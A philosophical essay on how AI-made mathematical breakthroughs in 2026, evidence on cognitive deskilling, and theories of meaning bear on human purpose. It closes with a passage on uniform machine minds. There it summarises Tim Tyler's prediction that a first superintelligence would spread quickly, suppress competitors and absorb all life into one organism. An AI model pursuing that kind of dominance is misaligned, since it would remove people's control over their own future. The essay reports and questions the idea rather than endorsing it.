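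The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn several numbers into equally many new ones using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps can be run backwards near every point, so that no two nearby points land in the same place. The conjecture was that such a map can be run backwards everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July 2026. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The map takes three numbers to three numbers and sends three different points to the same place.

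A patient reader can check that with pencil and paper, but finding the map is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Tao calculated that about 1,300 unwanted terms have to cancel at once, while a typical polynomial of the relevant kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought such a map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". His calculation doesn't show how Claude found it. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes another mathematician, Andrew Blumberg, as saying that this was just the kind of thing he would expect AI to do. That is a fair comment on how surprised experts should have been, but a critic who thought machines had no sense of where to look should have been very surprised.

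The Riemann hypothesis is, roughly, that the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, and he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organisations responsible for Lean announced the next day that the proof had passed their checks. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes his admission that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

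Even if Claude found the proof by search, as a sceptic might say, it must have had some learned sense of which arguments were worth trying, because there are far too many possible arguments to try them all. That sense is most of what mathematicians mean by intuition as an ability. The neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by looking much further ahead than any person could. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on 12 fields, more than any other, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Zador says he isn't a mathematician and that a program did the sorting, so the exact figures don't mean much. He thinks only an AI trained on the literature of every field could have searched so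 widely, which counts against his comparison with Deep Blue because it means the search depended on what Claude had learned.

Models such as Claude write out long chains of reasoning, and human mathematicians write things down too, but neither has a rule for choosing what to write next. A critic could deny that anything with explicit steps is intuitive, but that would also rule out the mathematicians' written work.

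### Seeing why

A few days after the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had not released an explanation in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says one would run to 60,000 pages. Mathematicians are in the position of someone who has checked on a calculator that consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 add up to a square, but has never seen the arrangement of dots that shows why.

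The Jacobian counterexample shows what it takes to get from one position to the other. People soon found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it to rely on as few unexplained coincidences as possible. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so three different pairs give the same cubic. Tao then adds a condition that keeps the root of the linear expression apart from the roots of the quadratic. Under this condition, two nearby pairs can't give the same cubic, although three distant ones still can. Understanding this removes most of the mystery.

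Some of the result is still unexplained. The explanation depends on a curved space in five dimensions being equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but says he has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, explains which terms appear in the map but not why they have the coefficients they do. Tao also discussed the problem with a chatbot, which confirmed some of his calculations, so AI can evidently help people understand things for themselves as well as spare them the need to.

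De Toffoli and Duede want the definition of a proof to include this kind of seeing. They think a proof should be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight, which the Riemann code has not yet done. By contrast, Thomas Hales writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. An engineer who relies on a theorem, for example, needs it to be true and may not care why. Hales knows the problem of reliability first-hand, because referees spent years on his computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and would say only that they were 99 per cent certain of it.

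The Riemann hypothesis can be proved and still not understood, and people can care about the difference. On 1 December, according to Plus' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof, even though they already knew the answer. Redefining "proof" to exclude the machine's is therefore unnecessary, and it looks like changing the rules after the fact.

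In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) suggests how understanding could suffer even if machines learn to explain themselves. When people write proofs, the parts they found hard tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. These traces show readers where to slow down and pass on some of a field's tacit knowledge. An AI can remove them, leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. He now proposes that mathematicians regard a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has checked it.

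Tao's evidence here is his own experience, and he might have learned faster from a clearer author. But the experience of seeing depends on the reader doing some of the work, as it did with the dots.

### The god of the gaps

Theologians use the phrase "god of the gaps" for the mistake of placing God in whatever science has not yet explained, which leaves less room for God with each discovery. Klowden and Tao warn that people can defend human uniqueness in the same way, by citing a shrinking list of things AI still can't do. The list shortened quickly in 2026. In August, Scientific American reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Zador reports that Tao said on a podcast in October that the problem needed something beyond current AI and guessed that people and machines might make further progress around 2050, but the proof came five weeks after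 the podcast.

One way to apply the warning is to ask whether a claim about human value would still hold if a machine could do the thing in question. Shannon Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman" mostly would. In 2023 she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She objects that people who use the word this way measure intelligence by tasks alone. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If people are judged by the same standard, a bereaved father who spends the evening sitting with his daughter has done nothing intelligent. A machine can be better than everyone at proving theorems without being more than human, just as a crane can lift more than anyone without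 being more than human.

Other parts of Vallor's case are more open to objection. She also wrote in 2024 that the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI. As a comparison of achievements, that was easier to defend then than it is now. She adds that an AI tool is "dark inside", with no feelings or awareness. She may be right about present systems, but if the case for human value depended on that, it would rest on another gap between people and AI, one that nobody knows how to measure.

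David Bromwich's argument also has one part about ability and another about experience. He points out that people can change their minds without learning a new fact, but this does not exclude machines. A model working on a proof may try one approach, find a flaw and switch to another without receiving any new information. His stronger point is that a complete record of someone's life would not be the same as having lived it. A machine, he writes, can produce a "credible counterfeit" of the decisions he might make by matching him with people who seem similar. Even if the counterfeit always recommended what he would have chosen after a week's thought, he would miss the experience of spending that week thinking.

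Mathematics is a difficult case for Bromwich's view that thinking grows out of bodily encounters, because no one can physically encounter a prime number. Klowden and Tao do say that human mathematicians draw on visual and physical intuition, but Claude's proofs suggest that bodily experience is only one way to reach such results. So Bromwich has described how people think and why one person's thinking can't replace another's, but not what all thinking requires.

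Klowden and Tao recommend astronomy as a model. Copernicus showed that the Earth was not the centre of the universe, but people went on caring about it more than about other planets. Human thought could similarly lose its central place and still matter to humans. Bernard Williams said something similar about the human species. This view does not depend on finding something that machines will never do, but it does not prevent people from giving up thinking of their own accord.

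### What the studies of atrophy measured

Cognitive offloading, or using a tool to spare the mind some work, is as old as writing. Steve Jobs described the computer as a bicycle for the mind, and Boyd calls AI an electric bicycle, which can take you further or let you coast. Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, repeats a gloomier phrase, "AI-induced cognitive atrophy". People use it loosely to cover losing a skill, failing to acquire one, and making less effort with a skill they still have, each of which requires different evidence.

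The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight suspicious spots. They compared only procedures done without the AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).

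A fall of six percentage points is large, and missed adenomas can kill. But the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random. The centres were also much busier after they introduced the AI, with 1,382 colonoscopies in all, including those that used it, and tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it seems unlikely that three months erased what they had learned. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight possible polyps and looked less carefully without it. Nobody tested whether their detection rate recovered, which would have helped to show whether they had lost skill or were just less vigilant.

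In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a widely reported MIT study, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest coordination between brain areas. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT still showed weaker coordination when they wrote alone.

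Critics stressed that only nine people moved from ChatGPT to writing alone. In a comment on the paper, Stankovic and colleagues (2026) also questioned the analysis of the brain recordings and the consistency of the reporting. The quotation result is probably sound but unsurprising, since people don't remember sentences they didn't write. It shows that the ChatGPT group put in less effort, but putting less effort into a task doesn't mean losing the ability to do it.

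Follow-ups in 2026 used stronger designs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools, and chose at random who could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the AI averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent. People who had asked the AI for explanations did much better than people who had let it write the code. The study shows people failing to learn a new skill rather than losing one they already had.

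Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical problems and reading comprehension. People who used an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then had to continue without it did worse than people who had never had one, and were more likely to give up. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget how fractions work, so this is a loss of persistence. It could become a loss of skill if giving up became a habit.

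The evidence that AI makes experts lose skills comes mainly from one observational study. The evidence that it stops beginners from acquiring them is better, and for humanists this effect may be the greater worry. A doctor who has become careless can practise without the machine and may soon regain the skill, but a person who never learned to read an X-ray or follow a proof has no earlier skill to regain and may not know what they are missing.

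### Abilities that nobody needs

If the machines never failed and people did lose these abilities, whether they had lost anything valuable in itself would depend on the ability. Doctors' skill at spotting adenomas, for example, exists for the patients' sake, and no patient would agree to a missed cancer to preserve it. If an AI found every adenoma, hardly anyone should mourn the loss of that skill.

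Mental arithmetic is a harder case. Clerks who added columns of figures for a living were mostly glad to stop, and few people feel they lose anything by using a phone to split a bill. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Feeling of Power" (1958), people have relied on computers for so long that they have forgotten how to multiply, until a technician rediscovers how to do it on paper. The generals want the method because human pilots would be cheaper than computers for guiding missiles. But the story ends with a man who multiplies nine by seven in his head, gets sixty-three, and feels powerful because he didn't need a computer.

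Some of his pleasure comes from independence, and some may come from novelty, since children who have to learn their tables rarely look so pleased. Seeing how numbers fit together seems worth keeping for its own sake. A person can do that without being quick at sums, as the dots suggest, and can be quick at sums without doing it. Arithmetic drill mattered mainly because it was how many people came to see anything in numbers. If they could learn to do so another way, losing the speed would matter little.

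The ability and the experience are harder to separate in navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 drivers and found that those who relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and the heavier users' spatial memory had declined more. Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter, but the researchers did measure an ability over time.

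A driver who follows spoken directions across a city arrives as surely as one who knows the way, and perhaps sooner, but the one who knows the way also knows that the market is behind the station and that the road floods by the bridge. In *Satellite Culture* (2005), the anthropologist Claudio Aporta and the philosopher Eric Higgs described a sharper contrast among Inuit hunters around Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, who had long found their way by the wind, the stars and snowdrifts shaped by the prevailing wind. Satellite receivers gave them valuable help getting home through fog, but also let younger hunters travel without learning to read the snow. Reading the snow was both a way to navigate and a way of being in contact with the land, and a hunter can't easily keep that contact without the skill.

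An ability that nobody needs therefore has final value when using it is itself a way of seeing something and no other way gives the same view. This affects how many people would have to keep the ability. A few trained navigators would be enough to guard against satellite failure, but other people would have to navigate for themselves to know the land in this way.

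## Human purpose when machines can do everything better

A hunter who reads the snow to find his way home has an obvious reason to read it well. Once he has a satellite receiver, he can still read the snow, but he needs another reason to do it. People who fear that AI will take away human purpose think something similar could happen to almost everything we do.

The word "purpose" can mean four things. Take a school bus driver as an example. An assigned purpose is what something or someone is for, according to whoever made or uses it. The school employs the driver to deliver forty children by half past eight. A pursued purpose is a goal that someone's own behaviour is directed towards. The driver's may be quite different from the school's, such as paying off her house. She has felt purpose when she experiences the driving as mattering, perhaps on an icy morning. She has a justified purpose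 if her aim is worth having, whether or not anyone feels that it is. Getting children safely to school is worth doing even on days when it bores her.

A driverless bus would end a bus driver's assigned purpose overnight. A generous pension could pay off her house, but she might still have nothing to do that mattered.

The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that a meaningful life needs both felt and justified purpose. She describes staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume. She does it out of love for someone worth loving, not for her own benefit or out of duty. Meaning arises, she says, when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person who loves crosswords and can afford to do them all day has the attraction without a worthy object. The same would be true of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone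 uphill for ever, if they took pity on him and made him enjoy it, as the philosopher Richard Taylor imagined in 1970.

Wolf knows that people will argue about which objects are worthy, but another of her requirements matters more for AI. A person has to create a worthy thing, protect it or otherwise do something for it, rather than only admire it from a distance. AI might leave people with nothing to do for their daughters or for music, even though daughters would be just as lovable and music just as beautiful.

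### When effort makes no difference

The argument that AI would remove purpose starts from the claim that much human purpose comes from being needed or from making a difference to how things turn out. If machines do every task better, the argument goes, human effort makes no difference, and people lose that purpose.

Human effort stops making a difference only when better machines are so plentiful that nobody has to wait for them. The best surgeon in the world doesn't make other surgeons pointless, because she can operate on only one patient at a time. Manufacturers could make many copies of a surgical robot, but chips and operating theatres are limited, and as long as patients are waiting, a slower human surgeon still saves lives. In December 2026, machines are roughly plentiful enough to meet the demand for passable translations and stock pictures, but not for most other things.

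The philosopher John Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, accepts much of the argument, although he would like paid work to disappear. He thinks jobs are insecure, subject people to their bosses' whims and take over their minds, and technology is making all this worse. But nobody can confine automation to the jobs people dislike. Machines able to do all the unpleasant work would also be good at making discoveries and relieving suffering, which many people would hope to do with their freedom. Even machines that only helped could make things too easy and "sever the connection between human activity and the goods" it aims at. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), Danaher had hoped people could avoid this by integrating themselves with the technology. He later judged that risky, partly because people who had become as productive as machines might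 end up back at work.

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) extends the argument to people's spare time. He supposes that people build superintelligence safely, govern it well and share in its wealth. They then reach what he calls "post-instrumentality", in which nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose. Exercise loses its practical point if tiny machines in the blood can keep you just as fit, and so does shopping for clothes if a system that knows your taste better than you do can choose them. Bostrom also includes parenting. The Independent quotes his suggestion that, once an AI could be a perfect substitute for a parent, by doing the job yourself you would be "slightly harming your child".

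According to Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, Bostrom finds that many activities we consider valuable in themselves are also, to a large extent, means to other ends. His examples give people a way to check this. Someone who says she runs for love of running can ask whether she would still go out in the rain if a pill did as much for her heart. But giving up an activity once it has no practical point doesn't prove that it was never valuable in itself. Cooking for a hungry family is a pleasure partly because they are hungry. If they could feel full at the press of a button, the cook might well stop, and she would have lost something good in itself that depended on being useful.

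Bostrom offers five defences against the worry that life in his utopia would be empty: pleasure, richer experience, activities done for their own sake, goals people invent to have something to strive for, and purposes that come from their ties to other people and traditions. An example of the last is a promise to visit a friend, which a machine can't keep for you because the friend is expecting you.

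### A utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had proposed something like Bostrom's invented goals nearly half a century earlier. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole, and the easiest way would be to carry it there and drop it in. The rules forbid this, and golfers accept them because the game can't exist without them.

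Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people want as soon as they want it. One inhabitant, John Striver, gets bored and takes up carpentry, although he could have a perfect house just by asking. Another, William Seeker, investigates scientific questions whose answers are already in the computers. Suits thought both were now playing games, since each had chosen a harder way to get something he could have at once. He believed game-playing would be the only occupation left and therefore the ideal of existence.

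Danaher adds that a game serves no higher purpose and that players know this, but he denies that their lives must therefore be poor. The skill, friendships and frustration of a cabinetmaker or chess master are real, and without customers to please, the cabinetmaker could take as long as the joints required. He points out that some people still learn to make swords by hand, though nobody needs a blacksmith to do so any more.

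Chess is the obvious test of whether people will keep doing something that machines do better. People have known since Deep Blue's win in 1997 that they were no longer the best players, and a phone can now beat the world champion, but they still play. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in December 2022. People also watch grandmaster tournaments with an engine on the screen showing when a player has blundered.

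A game needs its unnecessary obstacle, however. Most chess forbids players to consult a computer during a game, and cheating causes scandals. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, allows engines, and nearly every game in its recent world championship finals has been a draw. Players also want different things from a game. The Go champion Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo, retired in 2019 and explained that even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Presumably he had wanted to find the best moves anyone could play, as well as to beat other people.

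Chess is also an easy case because it was always a game. Few people besides the players depended on who won, so engines took away little practical purpose. A chess player might still worry about resembling Wolf's crossword addict. Playing chess well takes more imagination than filling in crosswords and belongs to a centuries-old tradition, so it has a better claim to be worth loving, but it is less clear that it could be enough for a whole life. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* agrees with Danaher that automation would reduce people's opportunities for achievement, but rejects games as the solution, arguing that life without paid work could still be meaningful enough in other ways.

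Suits seems to have had doubts too. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which Striver and Seeker decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves, and then everyone else, that houses built by people are better and that solved problems need solving again, and they outlaw the computers. In time people come to believe that carpentry and science are necessary for survival, and forget that these were games.

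### Where the result was the point

The games reply works badly for medicine. If a machine operates more safely than any person, a surgeon who insists on operating because she enjoys the challenge accepts an unnecessary obstacle, but her patient bears the risk. Danaher likewise argues that if self-driving cars are safer, people who insist on driving endanger others for no good reason, and that in many fields we might be morally obliged to step aside. So the reply doesn't preserve medicine as a purpose, and the surgeon would have to take up something else.

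Some of a doctor's work is keeping patients company, and a frightened patient may want a person in the room. People may not always be better than machines at comforting, though. In a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, health professionals compared written answers to patients' questions without knowing who had written them, and rated ChatGPT's as more empathetic than doctors'. But comfort involves more than written words, and a patient who wants her sister at the bedside wants her in particular, even if someone else would be more empathetic.

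Raising a child is harder to classify because the result matters enormously, and so does who does the raising. Bostrom's argument seems to treat parenting as a service to the child, which the best provider ought to supply. But most parents probably have a neighbour who is a little more patient than they are, and nobody believes they should hand their children over to her. The relationship between parent and child is valuable to both of them, and it can outweigh a slight harm to the child.

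It couldn't outweigh a large one. Courts already take children from parents who cannot look after them, and if human care amounted to neglect compared with the machine's, parents would have a strong reason to let the machine do most of it. They would still be the child's parents. But much of a parent's sense of purpose comes from being the person who gets up at three in the morning, and a mother whose baby settles faster with the machine might feel like a visitor. She would no longer be needed as the best available source of care, though she could still be wanted as a particular person.

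How much a scientist loses when machines do better research depends on why she does research. A researcher who wants to cure malaria should be delighted if a machine finds a cure first, because fewer children will die. She may also grieve for twenty years of work that turned out not to matter, and both feelings can be sincere. A researcher who mainly wanted to understand the parasite has lost less, because she can still study it and may have a great deal left to learn.

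### Whoever comes after

Many purposes also depend on people we will never meet. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argued this in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means only that other people live on after us. He asks you to imagine that you will live to a good age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He thinks that for most of us, many of our projects would no longer seem worth the trouble, even though our own lives would be no shorter. Cancer research would soon seem pointless because its benefits may be decades away, but writing a novel or passing on a craft might seem pointless too.

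To test whether this reaction is only horror at everyone dying suddenly, Scheffler also considers the scenario in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which people live out their natural lives but no more babies are born. He expects people would feel much the same gloom, and concludes that our projects depend on the existence of future strangers more than we usually notice.

This is a guess about how people would react, and some would surely go on enjoying music and their friends. An obvious objection is that we already know humanity will end one day and get on with our lives regardless. Scheffler discusses the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. Most of us find the boy funny, so we seem to rely on a long future rather than an endless one.

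If machines replaced humanity, some human projects would fare much worse than others. Machines don't get cancer, so a cure would be useless to them, but a theorem might remain useful. A novel would need readers who could care about it, and whether machines can care about anything is a separate question. Successionists who expect the human spirit to live on in AI models assume that machines could do for our projects what our grandchildren would have done, which might be true of mathematics but is hardly true of a family recipe.

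In a likelier future, people carry on, so Scheffler's condition holds, but machines do the work. A cancer researcher would have plenty of descendants to help but nothing to hand on to them, because machines would have finished the research by the time her first results were ready. People seem to want their successors to take something up from them, as well as to exist.

### Mathematicians in late 2026

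Mathematicians are the first large group of researchers to face this. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counted about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. After one of the 13 was solved in September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he never again expected to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Any more he proves will be for his own or other people's enjoyment or edification.

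Two days after the September announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, spoke to about 150 students and staff at Berkeley. He told them that their profession might not exist when they graduated. "You need to brace," he said. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the audience was so angry that he couldn't get through a slide without more questions. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results at once. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, cried that night and woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said.

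In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked another mourner, Steven Strogatz of Cornell, whether the grief was more than hurt pride. Strogatz described a letter in which Archimedes predicted that "there will be no lack of discoverers" to add to his theorems. Strogatz felt that Archimedes was writing to people like him. This is close to Scheffler's point, since Archimedes could leave problems unsolved because he trusted later people to take them up, while mathematicians today can't be sure that people will be needed to solve theirs.

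But AI also lets new people contribute to mathematics. Thompson mentions Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China who used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professionals had worked on for decades without success. Without AI, a doctor would have had little chance of doing this.

Mathematicians give different reasons for expecting their work to remain worthwhile. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that proving theorems was never the main point. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman's own work on the stability of black holes runs to more than two thousand pages. He can think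 of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows why the result holds, and that goal would remain however many proofs machines produced.

Klainerman also doubts that AI can invent new concepts, but this part of his case is much weaker. In July the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would be proposing insightful definitions and conjectures within a few years. Klainerman calls this irresponsible, particularly because it demoralises the young, but a demoralising prediction can still be correct. Klainerman also wrote in October that handing all theorem-proving to machines was still far off, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the following month.

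Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, looks for a human purpose that doesn't depend on the limits of machines' abilities. He says that mathematicians should decide which mathematics is worth doing, because "a machine cannot decide what matters to us". When critics accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts, he answers that doing so is their job. He argues that if somebody invented alchemy, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the value of gold the same day.

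Braverman freely admits that proofs have become easy to produce, so it would be unfair for a sceptic to liken this argument to Striver and Seeker persuading everybody that people still need to do the sums. Wolf's account raises a better objection. If mathematics matters only because mathematicians assign value to it, they could equally well assign it to crosswords, and their purpose would be felt without being justified. Braverman needs to give some reason why mathematics deserves the attention.

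Terence Tao's list of what mathematicians are trying to do includes understanding the world, training new mathematicians and creating works of lasting beauty, as well as solving problems. Tao observes that these goals used to advance together, so solving hard problems was a good measure of progress on all of them. AI can now solve hard problems without advancing the other goals. But nobody can understand a result on someone else's behalf, so a mathematician who wants to understand one has no easier route to give up and is not playing a game in Suits's sense.

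This leaves a mathematician with something worth doing, but they might not be paid for it. Yates retells the story of a student who asked Euclid what he would gain by learning geometry. Euclid had a servant give the student three coins, since he had to profit from what he learned, and threw him out. That answer suits someone who already has an income. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) offer a more practical one in *Mathematics of the Future*. They want universities to hire people for how well they understand, discuss and teach mathematics, and to stop treating papers as decisive.

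One of October's results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked". That same night she was reading the machine's paper. She found it horribly written and partly "alien craziness", and still thought there might be a more natural proof. Evidently she still wanted to understand why the conjecture was true, even though she could no longer be the first to prove it.

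### How people fare when nobody needs their work

Conti fears that AI will take away people's reasons to strive. Klainerman answers that robots could give everybody the help that only aristocrats used to have, leaving more time for family, friends and learning. There has never been a society in which machines did everything, so the nearest evidence comes from people who lost their jobs, retired or received money without having to work for it.

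The most famous study is of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed during the Depression, leaving most families without a wage. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their account in 1933. The unemployed had much more free time than before but did less with it. They borrowed far fewer library books, even though the library had stopped charging. Men dawdled in the street, and when the researchers asked how they had spent the day, many could hardly say what they had done between getting up and lunch. The women had lost jobs at the mill too, but they still had households to run, and they walked faster than the men.

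Marienthal suggests that people need something that makes demands on their time. But the people there were also poor, and some were hungry. The families the researchers called unbroken had nearly twice as much money to live on, allowing for family size, as those they called apathetic. Being out of work was also humiliating for the townspeople, because their neighbours in other towns still had jobs. A rich society where nobody worked would have neither this poverty nor this humiliation.

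Retirement takes away a person's job without the poverty or shame that can come with unemployment. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021) followed 8,113 older Americans and found that people's sense of purpose rose after they retired. The increase came mainly from poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. This is good evidence that a job can reduce a person's sense of purpose. It is weaker evidence about a world in which nobody is ever needed, because retired people, unlike an eighteen-year-old whom nobody has ever relied on, can look back on decades of usefulness and often have grandchildren to mind.

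Danaher cites experiments with basic income as evidence that people who receive money unconditionally don't become idle. The largest American trial since then gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month, and spent most of the extra time on leisure. So Danaher was roughly right. But $1,000 a month isn't enough to live on in most of the United States, and participants knew the payments would end, so most still had to work. The trial shows what people do when they need a job slightly less, which is only weak evidence of what they would do if they didn't need one at all.

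*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh that came closer to separating the effects of work from those of money. For two months, some refugees got simple paid work, others got the same money without the work, and a third group got neither. Paid work improved mental wellbeing considerably, while money alone did little. About two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

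The refugees were stuck in a camp where they could rarely work legally, so almost any occupation might have been a relief. The researchers created the jobs for the experiment, which gives some support to Bostrom's idea that invented goals could help. But the workers had reason to think that somebody wanted what they were doing. That would be harder to believe if everyone knew a machine could have done the work better in a second.

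## Whether a uniform machine mind would have purpose

If machines left people with nothing useful to do, purpose might still survive, because the machines would still be working. Successionists expect it to survive, and some think machines would have grander purposes than ours. Humanists often answer by describing one vast machine mind that runs everything and has no reason to do anything. Whether they are right depends partly on what "one mind" means and partly on which sense of purpose they mean: what the mind was built for, what it steers towards, whether its activity feels meaningful to it, or whether its aim is worth having.

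### Three kinds of uniformity

A uniform machine mind could be a single agent, many copies of one agent, or many different agents that share the same aims.

In his self-published essay *The Second Superintelligence*, Tim Tyler expects a single agent, because he thinks the first machine far cleverer than people will spread too quickly for any competitor to establish itself. It would also have a motive to stop competitors, since another powerful agent with different goals might one day get in its way. Tyler imagines that all life will eventually join into one organism, as cells once joined into bodies, and that this organism will never reproduce. He admits that the outcome could differ if academics or an open-source project released the technology to everyone. Several companies have built systems of roughly similar ability, so nobody yet has the head start his prediction needs.

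Many copies of one agent is closer to what exists now, since companies run millions of instances of the same model at once. In *Should The Future Be Human?* Alexander wonders whether a large number of them working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. The answer depends on more than their common origin. If a law firm assigned two copies of a model to opposite sides of a lawsuit, after a year they would have different memories and probably different opinions of the defendant. If they pooled everything they learned each night, they would be much closer to a hive. One way to tell the difference is that deleting one copy from a hive would lose a few hours' work, whereas deleting one from a nation would lose a history that no other copy has.

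Copies of an agent needn't share aims, because an aim may refer to the agent who has it. A thousand copies of a miser would each want money for itself, and they would soon come into conflict. A thousand copies of an agent that wants a fire put out would work together, but so would a thousand quite different agents that wanted the same fire put out.

Bostrom (2012) suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that software agents could swap memories, download skills and move between bodies, until a population of them was more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He thinks final goals might then be the best way to tell the agents apart. By that standard, a population with a single final goal would be a single agent, however many programs it contained.

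Distance, however, would work against uniformity. Light takes about a hundred thousand years to cross our galaxy, so a mind spread across it could not wait for a central authority to approve each decision. It would need local centres that acted on their own, and over a hundred thousand years these could become very different from one another. A single agent on the scale that successionists imagine would probably turn into many copies, whether it wanted to or not.

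### What merging might do to individuals

Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that joining minds together could end the separate ones. His evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that connects the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga studied such patients in the 1960s. When they showed each half of the brain something different, one half would invent explanations for the other's answers. In some patients, one hand would unbutton a shirt while the other tried to put it on.

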